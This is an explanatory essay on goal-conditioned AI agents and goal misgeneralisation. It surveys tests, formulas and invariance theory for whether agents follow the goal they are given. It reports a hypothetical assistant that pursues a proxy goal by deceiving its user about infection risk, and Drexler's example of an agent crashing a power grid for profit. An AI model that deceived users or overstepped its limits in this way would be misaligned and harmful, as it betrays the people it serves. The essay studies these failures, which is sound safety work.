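# Does Training on Vast Goal Spaces Make Generalist Agents Follow the Goal They Are Given?

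## What a decisive goal input would be

A goal-conditioned agent is an AI system that receives a goal along with its observations. The goal may be a formula, a sentence or a picture, and it can change from one episode (a single run of a task from start to finish) to the next. Researchers have trained such agents on very large collections of goals. DeepMind did so in XLand, a simulated world with automatically generated games, and later with SIMA, an agent that follows instructions in video games. One reason is that a single agent can then do the work of many. Another is the hope that an agent trained on enough different goals will learn to let the goal input alone determine which outcome it pursues. It is not obvious that training on many goals has this effect.

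### Agents that take a goal as an input

Most of these agents learn by reinforcement, imitation or both. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions in an environment and receives a numerical reward according to a rule its designers wrote. Training then makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. Imitation learning uses recordings of people or other agents instead of a reward, and training adjusts the program until its actions resemble the recorded ones. Both methods produce a policy, a rule that gives each available action a probability.

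An ordinary policy has the form π(a | h), the probability of action a given the history h of what the agent has observed and done so far in the episode. Because the goal is not an input, the designers fix it when they choose the reward or the recordings to train on, and they have to train again to change it. A goal-conditioned policy has the form π(a | h, g), where g is the goal input, so the same network with the same history can act differently when g changes.

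The survey *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) traces the idea of one agent with many goals to work by Kaelbling in 1993. Sutton and colleagues' 2011 architecture, Horde, kept a separate value function (an estimate of future reward) for each goal and updated all of them from the same experience. In 2015, Schaul and colleagues replaced the collection with one value function and one policy that both take the goal as an input. When each goal has its own policy, choosing a policy also chooses the goal, but a single network that receives the goal as one input among many can learn to give it little or no weight.

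Papers define goals differently. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) treats a goal as a yes-or-no test on states of the world, where f_g(s) equals 1 if state s satisfies goal g and 0 otherwise. Every state in which the agent holds the blue object passes the test for "take the blue object", wherever the agent is standing. The training reward can be based on this test. When the state is an image and the goal is a sentence, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that designers can instead reward similarity between the two, which they measure by turning both into vectors and comparing the vectors' directions. Besides the goal and its reward, *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025) includes a continuation function that sets the timescale for achieving the goal.

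An agent learns slowly from a yes-or-no reward because a beginner almost never earns it. *Hindsight Experience Replay* addresses this by relabeling failures. Suppose an agent with the goal "take the blue object" takes the red one instead. Its record is still a valid example of how to take the red object, so the training program can store it a second time under that goal.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

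*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent in a simulated 3D world that earns reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. The order changes at random from episode to episode, and the agent has to discover it. During training, a partner bot that visited the spheres correctly was often present, and the agent learned to follow the bot and to remember the order after it disappeared. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the partner with an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent steered around obstacles as skilfully as before, but it followed the anti-expert from one wrong sphere to the next and scored far worse than a random policy. It could observe its own past reward the whole time, so it had the information it needed to correct its behaviour.

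The agent with the flipped view is incompetent, whereas the agent that follows the anti-expert shows goal misgeneralisation, which means it competently pursues an unintended goal in situations unlike those of training. Shah and colleagues require two things for goal misgeneralisation. First, the model must still have the capabilities that the intended goal requires in the new situation, which they take to mean that a little further tuning would make it perform the task well. Second, its behaviour must fit some other goal and not the intended one. Their definition does not require an internal representation of a goal, so an agent can "pursue" a goal in this sense without wanting anything.

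Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define goal misgeneralization only for reinforcement learning. By their definition, it occurs when a policy gets low reward in a new environment and a model of a reward-seeking agent predicts its actions better than a model of a policy that optimises nothing. In their example from the platform game CoinRun, an agent kept running to the end of the level after the experimenters had moved the coin elsewhere.

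Specification gaming is a different fault, in which the reward itself is badly written. The sphere task would have been an example if its designers had rewarded the agent for staying close to its partner, because following the anti-expert would then have earned reward. In fact, they rewarded it only for visiting spheres. That reward was correct in every episode the agent encountered, but it was also compatible with more than one goal.

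*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with two learned models, a world model that predicts how the world responds to its actions and a reward model that predicts how much reward each result brings. Improving the world model will probably make the agent less clumsy. But if the reward model has a systematic bias, a better world model also makes the agent better at reaching the wrong goal.

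### Proxies and the cues behind them

Shah and colleagues also give a hypothetical example. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, an AI assistant learns to arrange Alice's social life. Alice likes to meet her friends over dinner, so nearly every meeting that pleases her takes place in a restaurant. The link between restaurants and Alice's approval is a spurious correlation, which holds throughout training but need not hold elsewhere. "Book restaurants" is a proxy goal, an unintended goal that earns about the same reward during training as the intended one, "arrange meetings where Alice prefers". When the pandemic arrives, Alice asks for a video call, but the assistant presses her to go to the restaurant and misinforms her about infection to get her there.

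*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls the general condition goal-environment ambiguity, in which two goals produce the same behaviour during training but different behaviour outside it. Telling them apart requires a distinguishing task, one where the two goals call for different behaviour. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, illustrate the ambiguity with a mouse in a maze where the cheese is usually in the top-left corner. When the cheese is there, "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" produce the same path.

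Which of the compatible goals an agent ends up with depends on what its network and training method learn most easily. Langosco and colleagues expect proxies that rest on simpler features, or that bring reward more often, to have the advantage, but predicting the outcome in a particular case is harder. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze and then let it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem, which matched the original goal in colour but not in shape, 89% of the time. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) reports a much larger set of maze experiments with coloured shapes, in which shape tended to outweigh colour. The results do not contradict each other, because the objects and the training differed, but they give a designer little guidance. Brown and Young also found that a single score per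 object predicted, for about 90% of the held-out pairs, which of the two objects an agent would choose more often. None of these agents had a goal input, so these consistent choices came entirely from training.

### Ablation, swap and conflict

A goal input is decisive if it determines which outcome the agent pursues, even when other cues point to a different one. Researchers can check for this with three tests, each more demanding than the last. An ablation test removes the goal input and measures how far performance falls. A swap test changes the goal but not the scene and checks whether behaviour changes to match. A conflict test gives the agent a goal that contradicts a cue it has learned to rely on.

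An agent is in a room with a red object and a blue one, and a coin toss decides which one it is told to take. In half of the training rooms, a helper stands beside the requested object. The other rooms have no helper. We can compare three policies. The goal-blind policy acts on its observations and ignores the instruction. It goes to the helper's object, or guesses if there is no helper. The mixed policy goes to the helper's object if there is a helper and otherwise follows the instruction. The obedient policy follows the instruction in every room, and picks at random if it has none.

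| | Goal-blind | Mixed | Obedient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success in training | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Ablation: success without the instruction | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| Swap: no helper, "blue" becomes "red" | no systematic change | switches to red | switches to red |
| Conflict: helper beside red, "take the blue one" | takes red | takes red | takes blue |

The mixed policy passes the ablation test because it needs the instruction in every room without a helper, and it passes the swap test in those same rooms. But when the helper stands beside the wrong object, the instruction has no influence. Both policies score 100% in training, so training gives no reason to prefer the obedient one, and following a person across a room may well be easier to learn than matching a word to a colour.

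Ablation also has a second weakness as evidence. A network that was never trained on empty instructions may score lower simply because the input is unfamiliar, regardless of what the missing instruction said. A swap test avoids this problem because both instructions are familiar, but its strength as evidence depends on the scene. If the helper had stood beside the blue object, "take the red one" would have contradicted the helper, and the swap would already have been a conflict test. Reports of successful swaps are therefore more informative when they describe the scenes.

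Failing a conflict test does not by itself prove goal misgeneralisation, because the agent may be unable to pick up the blue object. The swap test helps here by showing that it can. Passing is evidence only about the cue tested. An agent that ignores a misplaced helper may still go wrong when the blue object lies in a corner where no requested object has ever been. Experimenters have to suspect a cue before they can set it against the goal, so in practice these tests are decisive only for the cues they thought to test.

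### Why it matters where an agent's ends come from

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, makes an influential argument for building AI systems around bounded tasks. Drexler starts from a worry that the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in detail: for a wide range of final goals, an intelligent agent would find it useful to preserve itself and acquire resources. Drexler points out that this argument concerns goals that extend indefinitely into the future. A translation system has no goal beyond translating the current sentence, and making it more intelligent does not give it one. For a task with limits on scope and duration, long-term subgoals waste resources, and training that penalizes resource use will tend to weed them out.

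He extends this to agents with broad training, arguing that learning even an unlimited range of bounded tasks does not naturally produce anything like a person's life goals. People expect otherwise because the intelligent creatures they know evolved under competition and learn from one continuous life.

If the goal input is decisive, the agent's goal in each episode is the one the user supplied, and it ends with the episode. Users can read that goal, and operators can restrict which goals the system accepts. An agent with a proxy goal pursues the same goal in every episode, and nobody wrote that goal down. Alice's assistant shows the resulting gap in Drexler's argument. Each booking is a small, bounded task, but the assistant's preference for restaurants persists across all of them.

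An agent that fails a conflict test has not shown that it has a lasting purpose, because the proxy goal it follows may be no more ambitious than the instruction it displaces. "Take whatever the helper stands beside" is one such goal. A decisive goal input makes a system easier to bound, but someone still has to choose the bounds, and the input offers no protection against a terrible goal. Drexler describes how a reinforcement-learning system with internet access and the objective of maximising the flow of money into certain accounts might crash a power grid to profit from a bet on falling share prices.

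### Two answers about diversity

Shah and colleagues present both competing answers. The hopeful one is that goal misgeneralisation requires a situation that was absent from training and in which the intended goal and the proxy disagree, so designers should put more situations into training. The sphere agent's developers suggested training it with a wider range of partners, including unreliable ones. In the room with two objects, the equivalent is a helper who sometimes stands in the wrong place. A vast goal space might supply such situations without anyone planning them. If a generator draws goals independently of scenes, the scene doesn't indicate what the agent should do, and only a policy that uses the goal input can earn full reward.

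The sceptical answer is that varying some parts of training leaves other correlations intact. Langosco and colleagues trained their agents on procedurally generated game levels from a suite designed for diversity, but the coin was at the end of every level. They concluded that the agents needed "diversity of a different sort". The same problem arises with goals in the room example. If the room had ten thousand objects instead of two, and the goal were chosen among them at random, the mixed policy would still score 100% as long as the helper was always right. Shah and colleagues doubt that anyone can anticipate every relevant kind of variation before deployment, because many features of the world stay fixed throughout training and so nobody thinks of them as features.

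Success on held-out tasks, which designers reserve for evaluation, cannot settle whether an agent follows the goal it is given if the same generator produced the training tasks. The goals may be new to the agent, but the helper still stands in the right place.

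## Theory: when training rewards reading the goal

Training pushes a policy to use its goal input only as far as doing so increases reward or brings its actions closer to the recorded ones. In simple settings, designers can calculate this benefit before training by comparing the best possible policy with the best possible goal-blind policy on the same mix of scenes and goals. The difference in performance is the gain from reading the goal, where "reading" means only that the policy's actions depend on the goal input.

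### The best a goal-blind policy can do

Each episode starts with a scene s and a goal g, and P(g | s) is the probability that the agent receives goal g in scene s. To keep the calculation short, we assume that no course of action achieves two of the goals possible in a scene, that the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and that the agent does not see its reward during the episode.

A goal-blind policy must choose what to do from the scene alone. If it does what goal g requires, it succeeds only when the goal happens to be g, which has probability P(g | s). Choosing at random among several behaviours does not help, because the result is an average of these probabilities, and an average cannot exceed its largest term. The best goal-blind policy therefore always pursues the most likely goal for the scene. Its success rate over all of training is

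E_s[max_g P(g | s)],

where max_g picks out the probability of the most likely goal and E_s averages over scenes, weighted by how often each one occurs. A fully capable policy that reads the goal earns 1 everywhere, so the gain from reading is

1 − E_s[max_g P(g | s)].

Suppose there are 1,000 rooms and 1,000 goals, and each room always comes with its own goal. A policy that has learned which goal goes with each room earns full reward without its goal input, so the gain from reading the goal is 0. If there are only two goals and a coin toss decides between them in every room, the best goal-blind policy earns 0.5 and the gain is 0.5. If there are two goals but users request each room's usual one 98% of the time, the best goal-blind policy earns 0.98 and the gain is 0.02.

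The incentive to read the goal depends on how unpredictable the goal remains once the policy has seen the scene. An agent with a thousand goals may therefore have no incentive to read any of them, while an agent with two has a strong one. The number of goals, n, only limits the gain from reading the goal, which is at most 1 − 1/n and reaches that value only if all n goals are equally likely in every scene.

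Experiments on robots fit this well. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations*, trained a small robot policy both with and without the instruction. They tested it on LIBERO-Goal, a group of ten simulated tasks for one robot arm that all share a single scene. The formula gives the best goal-blind policy a success rate of 10% on these tasks. The policy trained without the instruction succeeded 9.2% of the time, and the policy trained with it 95.8%. RoboTwin 2.0, a collection for two-armed robots, has fifty tasks, but each scene identifies its task, and removing the instruction raised success by about 2.7 points. Chen and colleagues trained with one random seed, so this small rise may be chance, but the 86.6-point drop on LIBERO-Goal is far too large to be. Because they retrained the policy without instructions, the drop also cannot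 be explained by an unfamiliar blank input, as it might be if the instruction were removed only at test time.

*LangForce* (2026) reports a similar comparison on 24 simulated tasks, where a robot model succeeded 47.8% of the time with the instruction and 44.6% without it. Neither version is fully capable, so the formula must account for capability. If a policy succeeds in a fraction c of the episodes in which it attempts the right task, the gain from reading the goal is multiplied by c. A new policy that succeeds in one attempt in ten gains only 0.05 from reading the goal in the coin-toss room, so the incentive to read it is weakest early in training.

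### Stopping short of the optimum

If training always found the best policy, any positive gain would be enough. In practice, training stops after a limited amount of computation. Abdel Sadek and colleagues model this as approximate optimisation, in which training may produce any policy whose expected reward is within some tolerance ε of the maximum.

With a tolerance of 0.02, a goal-blind policy can survive training in the rooms with a usual task, because it earns 0.98 out of a maximum of 1. It succeeds whenever the user wants the usual thing and fails whenever the user wants something else. If it is then deployed where half of the requests are unusual, its success rate drops to 50%.

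Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version for proxy goals. If distinguishing tasks make up a share of training no larger than ε, at least one policy within the tolerance pursues the proxy goal to the full and does badly once such tasks become common. The theorem establishes that this outcome is possible, without giving its probability, and designers do not know ε in advance. In the experiments that accompany it, the share of distinguishing mazes that prevented the fault was about 10% in two environments and about 1% in a third. (The paper's minimax-regret objective, which concentrates training on situations where the agent misses the most reward, removes this dependence on the share in theory.)

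Adding goals can therefore weaken the incentive to read them. Suppose an agent trains only in the coin-toss room, where the gain from reading the goal is 0.5. Its designers then add a thousand new rooms, each with its own fixed task, until the coin-toss room accounts for one episode in fifty. The agent now has five hundred times as many goals, but the average gain from reading them has fallen to 0.01. A tolerance of 0.02 would have ruled out the goal-blind policy before, but now allows it.

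### How goals and scenes come together

Designers who generate their own tasks control P(g | s). The obvious choice is to draw the goal independently of the scene. The robot tasks in *Hindsight Experience Replay* come close, because the program randomises both an object's starting position and the target the robot must move it to.

Goals are harder to keep independent of scenes when some goals are impossible in some scenes. If a room contains only a red object, a sensible generator discards "take the blue object" and leaves the agent with one goal. A thousand rooms, each with a different single object, would then give a thousand goals that the agent never has to read. The agent gains from reading the goal only if scenes regularly offer several achievable goals. Selecting tasks by difficulty can also link goals to scenes, which is a risk for XLand, where the training tasks change in response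 to the agent's performance.

Researchers met the same problem in meta-learning, which trains a model to pick up new tasks from a few examples. The examples serve as the goal input, since they tell the model which task it faces. *Meta-Learning without Memorization* (2019) points out that if a single model can solve all the training tasks at once, it can ignore the examples. The usual remedy is to make the tasks conflict, for instance by shuffling the labels so that the same picture belongs to class 1 in one task and class 2 in another. In terms of the formula, shuffling makes the correct answer unpredictable from the picture alone. *Meta-Learning Requires Meta-Augmentation* (2020) extends this remedy to other random changes.

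Demonstrations seldom have this property, because the people who record them tend to do what suits the scene. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, derive the consequences for imitation learning. They measure the unpredictability of the instruction by its entropy, H(ℓ | v), which is the average number of bits it takes to specify the instruction ℓ to someone who can already see the image v. It is 1 bit for a coin toss, about 0.14 bits for the 98% rooms and 0 when the scene fixes the goal. The improvement that the instruction brings to predictions of the action a is

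H(a | v) − H(a | v, ℓ) ≤ H(ℓ | v).

If the entropy on the right is at most ε, a policy that uses only the image can come within ε of the lowest possible imitation loss. Xu and colleagues give the example of a drawer. If the picture shows one, the instruction is probably to open or close it. But the picture shows which of these two goals applies only if it also shows whether the drawer is already open.

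They conclude that training ends in a vision-only policy. The inequality supports a weaker claim, that such a policy is only slightly worse than one that also uses the instruction. They also blame the structure of the data, in which a demonstration contains many images and actions but only one instruction. That cannot be the whole explanation, because LIBERO-Goal has the same structure, and several robot models in Chen and colleagues' comparison succeed on it more than 90% of the time.

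Long demonstrations do weaken the incentive in another way. Once the arm is on its way to the red object, the images and earlier actions reveal the goal, and the instruction adds little. For a policy that sees the whole history, the information the instruction adds about the actions, summed over all steps, cannot exceed the instruction's entropy at the start. If a coin toss chooses between two goals at the start of a 100-step demonstration, the instruction adds at most 0.01 bits per step on average. Ignoring the instruction therefore barely raises the average loss per step, even though doing so halves the robot's success rate.

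An imitator that ignores its goal also does slightly worse than the baseline, because it copies the mixture of tasks in the recordings instead of always choosing the most common one. In the 98% rooms, it would do the usual task 98% of the time and the other task 2% of the time, regardless of the request, and would succeed in about 96% of episodes.

### Hindsight relabelling

Reinforcement-learning programs often store past episodes and train on them repeatedly, which can also change the mix of goals. Hindsight relabelling stores an episode again under a goal that it happened to reach. This is valid because the goal influences the agent's actions but not how the world responds to them. To relabel an episode, the program needs a way to find a goal that the episode achieved and, as *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) notes, a reward function that it can evaluate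 for the new goal.

*Hindsight Experience Replay* demonstrates the benefit of relabelling with a puzzle. The agent sees a row of n bits, flips one bit at a time and receives a reward of −1 at every step until the row matches a target. A standard learning algorithm solved the puzzle for rows of up to 13 bits, and adding relabelling raised the limit to 50.

But relabelling replaces goals that the designers sampled with goals that the agent's habits produced. Suppose an agent in the coin-toss room always takes the red object early in training. If the program relabels every episode with its outcome, every stored goal is "red", and a policy that always takes the red object fits the data perfectly. *Hindsight Experience Replay* also keeps each episode under its original goal, so with equal numbers of both kinds, a quarter of the stored episodes are failures with the goal "blue". *Generalized Back-Stepping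 Experience Replay in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2024) describes a common setting that relabels 80% of the episodes in each training batch, which would leave 10% with the goal "blue" in this room. Relabelling therefore reduces the share of the training data in which a goal-blind policy goes wrong, even though reading the goal is still worth 0.5 in new episodes.

Goal-conditioned supervised learning drops reward altogether and trains the policy to imitate its own relabelled episodes. In *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure*, Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2025) argue that treating every failure as a success at some other goal reinforces early habits and discards what the episode revealed about the original goal. Their method uses each episode as an example of how to reach the state where it ended and, if that state is far from the original goal, also as evidence against the actions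 taken. The program learns its measure of distance from the agent's own experience. They report that agents trained this way overcame their initial biases.

Relabelling does much less harm when behaviour varies. If the agent takes each object half of the time, the relabelled goals match the actions, and a policy has to read the goal to predict which object comes next. Replacement goals can also come from outside the episode. *Goal Sets, Not Goal States* (2026) uses a mixture of the current state, a later state from the same episode and a random state from the whole dataset. An episode usually fails to reach a random state, so the training data show the same actions succeeding for one goal and failing for another. An estimate of reward that ignores the goal cannot reproduce this difference.

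### When the agent sees its reward

An agent that can see its reward may discover the goal by trial and error. In the coin-toss room, a goal-blind policy could take the red object and, if no reward arrives, switch to the blue one. If success depends only on holding the right object at the end, this policy always succeeds, so the gain from reading the goal is 0.

The gain from reading the goal is larger if reward accumulates for as long as the goal is satisfied. Suppose an episode lasts 900 steps, and reaching either object, or crossing from one to the other, takes 100. A policy that reads the goal spends 800 steps at the right object. A goal-blind policy that sees its reward spends 800 steps there if its first guess is right and 700 if it is wrong, so it loses only about 6% on average. If it can't see its reward, it can do no better than choose one object and stay there, which gives 400 rewarded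 steps on average, a loss of half. With a thousand objects in the room, searching would take far too long even for an agent that sees its reward, so here the number of goals does matter.

In XLand, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021, *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*) give the agent a reward of 1 for every step on which the goal is satisfied but keep the reward out of its observations. That blocks this kind of search only if nothing else in the scene signals success. A door that opens when the agent picks up the right object would help it search just as well as a visible reward.

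### What the formula leaves out

Goals often overlap. Suppose an agent receives one of three equally likely goals: hold the purple or the yellow sphere, hold the yellow or the black one, or hold the black or the purple one. The formula gives a gain of 2/3. But any one sphere satisfies two of the three goals, so a policy that ignores the goal and always picks up the yellow sphere averages a reward of 2/3, and the true gain is 1/3. XLand's goals are "and/or" formulas of this kind. Stooke and colleagues define the distance between two goals as the fraction of possible combinations of conditions in which exactly one of them is satisfied. When the goals possible in a scene are close together, a policy loses little reward by confusing them.

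Partial credit also narrows the difference. If the coin-toss room paid 0.5 for reaching the table where both objects lie and another 0.5 for taking the right one, a goal-blind policy would earn 0.75. A more general formula covers both complications. Let R(b, g) be the expected reward that behaviour b earns in the scene under goal g. The gain is then

E_s[E_g max_b R(b, g) − max_b E_g R(b, g)],

where E_g averages over the goals possible in the scene. It is the difference between choosing a behaviour after learning the goal and choosing it before.

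Even the exact gain does not determine what a network learns, because some policies come to depend on the instruction when the gain is close to zero. In LIBERO-Object, each target comes with its own arrangement of other objects, so the layout predicts the task (*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, 2026). *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) reports that, with an empty instruction, success there fell from 100% to 96% for OpenVLA-OFT, from 91% to 32% for π0.5, and from 89% to zero for SmolVLA. The unfamiliar input may explain part of the drop, but the models clearly differ in how much they rely on an instruction they didn't need.

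A large gain does not guarantee success either. On LIBERO-Goal the gain is 0.9, the most that ten goals allow. One of Chen and colleagues' variants, with a different image network, identified the requested task in every episode but completed it only 37% of the time. They conclude that it lacked the fine visual detail the task required. In *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026), changing the instruction altered robot policies' intermediate action predictions, but the robots still mostly picked up the object that usually went with the scene.

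A policy can also use the goal input perfectly in training without learning what the words mean. If the only instructions are "take the red one" and "take the blue one", the letter "u" is enough to tell them apart, and "take the purple one" might send the agent to the blue object. Such tricks are harder to sustain when the policy has thousands of instructions to distinguish. This is a better argument for a vast goal space than the size of the incentive to read the goal.

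Finally, the gain is an average over scenes. In the earlier example of the room with a helper, the best goal-blind policy succeeds 75% of the time, so the gain is 0.25, and all of it comes from the episodes without a helper. When the helper is present, training gives the policy no incentive to follow the instruction.

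## Theory: which correlations survive wide variation

A policy can depend on its goal input and still misread it. Suppose instructions name a colour and a shape, such as "take the purple sphere", and every training room contains exactly one object of the requested colour. A policy that uses the colour word and ignores the shape word succeeds in every episode. It passes an ablation test because it does worse without the instruction. It also passes a swap test, because "take the yellow cube" sends it to the yellow object. The goal-blind formula does not detect the fault either, since it only compares using the goal with ignoring it. Finding the fault requires a distinguishing task, such as a room with both a purple sphere and a purple cube.

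### What variation catches

A task generator can produce such rooms without anyone suspecting the fault. Suppose eight colours and five shapes make 40 kinds of object. The generator picks a target, then draws each of the three other objects at random from the remaining 39 kinds. In about 28% of rooms, at least one of the three shares the target's colour. A policy that reads only the colour, and guesses when several objects match, succeeds about 86% of the time. A policy that reads the whole instruction succeeds every time. The gap of 14 points is much larger than the tolerance of 0.02 in the earlier examples, so training should remove the misreading.

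But suppose the same generator makes every sphere half a metre wide and everything else larger. The policy can then treat "sphere" as meaning "small", and adding rooms, colours or instructions will never lower its reward. The error will matter the first time someone asks for a large purple sphere next to a small purple cube.

### A count of surviving links

A rough count shows how quickly variation removes accidental links and where it stops. The numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose there are 1,000 accidental links between cues and success, and each new family of tasks has a 1% chance of breaking any given link, independently of the others. The expected number of links that no family has broken after 500 families is

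1,000 × 0.99^500 ≈ 6.6.

After 1,000 families, the expected number of unbroken links is about 0.04. This is the most optimistic case for diversity, because every link is equally easy to break. Suppose instead that 900 links each have a 1% chance of breaking in each family, 90 have a 0.01% chance, and the generator never varies the remaining 10.

| Task families | Unbroken links, all equally easy to break | Unbroken links, mixed case |
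|---|---|---|
| 100 | 366 | 429 |
| 500 | 6.6 | 102 |
| 10,000 | about 0 | 43 |
| 1,000,000 | about 0 | 10 |

In the mixed case, the first few hundred families remove most of the links. After that, progress depends on rare variations. The last ten links are never removed, and held-out tasks from the same generator cannot reveal them.

A policy may keep relying on a link that breaks only once in training. If 500 families each supply an equal share of training, a link with a 1% chance of breaking per family breaks in about five of them, or 1% of training. Suppose a policy that relies on the link fails completely in those families, and that training tolerates any loss below 2%. Then only links that break in at least ten families, on average about 31 of the 1,000, are certain to lose their influence. With 10,000 families, even fewer are certain to lose it. Nearly every link breaks somewhere,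 but each breaks in close to 1% of training, so almost none reaches 2%. Adding more families of the same kind doesn't change the expected share of training in which a link breaks.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues' minimax-regret training is meant to solve this problem of proportions, but it can't help with the ten permanent links because it selects only tasks the generator can produce.

### Keeping the environments apart

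The count treats each link as a separate cue that either holds or breaks. Real cues are often more reliable in some places than in others, and a learner might use these differences to work out which cues to distrust. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) develops this idea for prediction problems. In its example, a classifier that has to tell cows from camels in photographs can learn to recognise the landscape, because most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand. If 80% of the cows in one country's pictures are on grass and 90% in another's, the difference is evidence that grass is not what makes something a cow. Mixing the two sets of pictures destroys this evidence.

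They call each source of data an environment, which for a goal-conditioned agent would correspond to a task family. A small numerical example shows what can go wrong when training pools the data. A quantity X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂:

- Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²
- X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

X₁ also has variance σ², which is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. If we predict Y from X₁ alone, the best weight is 1 in both environments. Adding X₂ improves the prediction, but the best weight on X₂ is 10/11 in the first environment and 20/21 in the second. If we pool the two environments in equal parts, the best weights are 1/16 on X₁ and 15/16 on X₂. The pooled prediction relies almost entirely on X₂, which is an effect of Y, so it fails badly if somebody sets X₂ to a million.

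Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) requires a representation (a way of turning observations into features) for which the same classifier is optimal in every training environment. A representation that keeps only X₁ meets this requirement, but one that also keeps X₂ does not, because the best weights then differ between the two environments.

Unlike the predictor of Y, an agent that correctly interprets a clear instruction and can see the whole room gains nothing from an unreliable cue, because the instruction determines which object is correct. The cue becomes useful when the intended feature is hard to see. From across a large room, an agent may make out an object's colour well before its shape, and heading for the nearest purple object then saves time on average.

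The requirement only excludes correlations that vary between environments. If every cow in both countries stood on grass, a classifier based on grass would be optimal in both, and nothing in the data would show that grass was the wrong feature. Likewise, nothing in the training data shows that the policy is wrong to read "sphere" as "small".

### How many environments are enough

For linear prediction rules, which are weighted sums of their inputs, there are theorems about how many training environments are needed. Arjovsky and colleagues assume that the observations are a linear mixture of stable and spurious quantities. If there are d observed variables and the representation keeps r independent combinations of them, then d − r + d/r training environments are enough for a rule that is invariant across those environments to be invariant across all environments. With 100 variables and r =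 10, that means 100 training environments. Each one has to differ from the others in a way that rules out some of the remaining candidate rules, so two random halves of the same dataset do not count as two environments.

Arjovsky and colleagues consider their theorem pessimistic and report that two environments were often enough in their experiments. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) finds exactly how many environments are needed in a related problem. In its model, each example has a label of +1 or −1, some stable features whose relation to the label is the same everywhere, and d_e spurious features whose relation to the label changes between environments. The paper assumes unlimited data from every environment. If there are more than d_e environments, IRM finds the best rule that uses only stable features, apart from degenerate cases. If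 there are d_e or fewer, and their average spurious features are linearly independent, the best solution to the IRM problem uses spurious features.

A learner can combine unreliable cues into one that looks reliable. Suppose two spurious features have equal noise, and their average values for examples with the label +1 are 3 and 1 in one environment and 1 and 3 in another. (For the label −1, the signs are reversed.) Each feature's average changes between environments, but their sum averages 4 in both and predicts the label equally well in each, so IRM can't rule it out. If the averages become −2 and −2 in a new environment, the sum points to the wrong label. A third training environment, with averages of 2 and −1, would have ruled out any such combination, because no weighting of the two features gives the same nonzero average in all three.

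The count of surviving links therefore overstates how much diversity helps. Both of these features varied, so neither would have been counted as a surviving link, but together they formed a new link that survived. Rosenfeld and colleagues also prove that a rule built only from spurious features can have lower training error than the best stable rule, provided the combined cue is strong enough. In that case, the spurious rule looks better by every measure available during training.

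These results imply that the size of a goal space should be judged by the number of environments that differ in how the cues relate to success, compared with the number of cues. A generator that always places objects, helpers and obstacles by the same rules can produce a billion goals but only a few such environments.

### When the rules are not linear

Neural networks can compute more than weighted sums. Arjovsky and colleagues tried to extend their theorem to the non-linear case but could not find a suitable condition on how diverse the environments must be. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) restates the guarantee for linear models only.

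Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a rule that behaves well in training and badly elsewhere. They draw a ball around the typical spurious features of each training environment, making the balls large enough to contain almost all the training examples. The rule matches the best stable rule inside the balls by using only the stable features, but outside them it uses all the features, as ordinary training on the pooled data would teach it to. When there are many spurious features, so little training data falls outside the balls that IRM's penalty on unstable rules is close to zero.

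In a new environment far enough from all the training environments, nearly every example falls outside the balls, and the rule relies on spurious cues. If those cues are now correlated strongly enough with the wrong answers, the rule gets more than about 97% of its answers wrong, which is much worse than guessing. Such rules can be excluded only if the training environments approximately cover the space of possible environments. But then, Rosenfeld and colleagues note, ordinary training could be expected to do just as well.

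A policy that treats "sphere" as meaning "small" could go undetected in the same way. It might go by shape in every kind of room that training contained and by size in all others, so it would make no mistakes until it reached an unfamiliar room. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that such a rule exists and that training data provide almost no evidence against it, but not that training produces it. A network trained by small adjustments may well learn a rule that treats all rooms alike, for reasons unrelated to the amount of evidence.

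### Low regret across shifts requires a causal model

Other theorems show what an agent must know if it does well under wide variation. Their measure of success is regret, the reward an agent misses compared with the best possible policy on the same task. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that makes a single decision and receives a reward that depends on the decision and the state of its environment. The environment is a causal network, which records which variables influence which others and how strongly. The agent has to cope with local interventions, which change one or more variables independently of the rest, such as moving an object or fixing a switch in one position. It also has to cope with random mixtures of these changes, and it knows which change has occurred.

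They make three further assumptions. The agent's decision does not affect the parts of the environment that determine its reward, as when a doctor diagnoses a patient but does not treat them. The best decision depends on how likely the different states of the environment are. The reward function is known and never changes.

Under these assumptions, if an agent is optimal under all such shifts, its policies reveal the whole causal network behind its reward. This holds for almost all environments, in the sense that the exceptions have probability zero if the environment's parameters come from a smooth distribution. If the agent has a small regret δ, its policies reveal an approximate network, with errors that grow in proportion to δ. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal network is enough to find good policies for any reward that depends on its variables.

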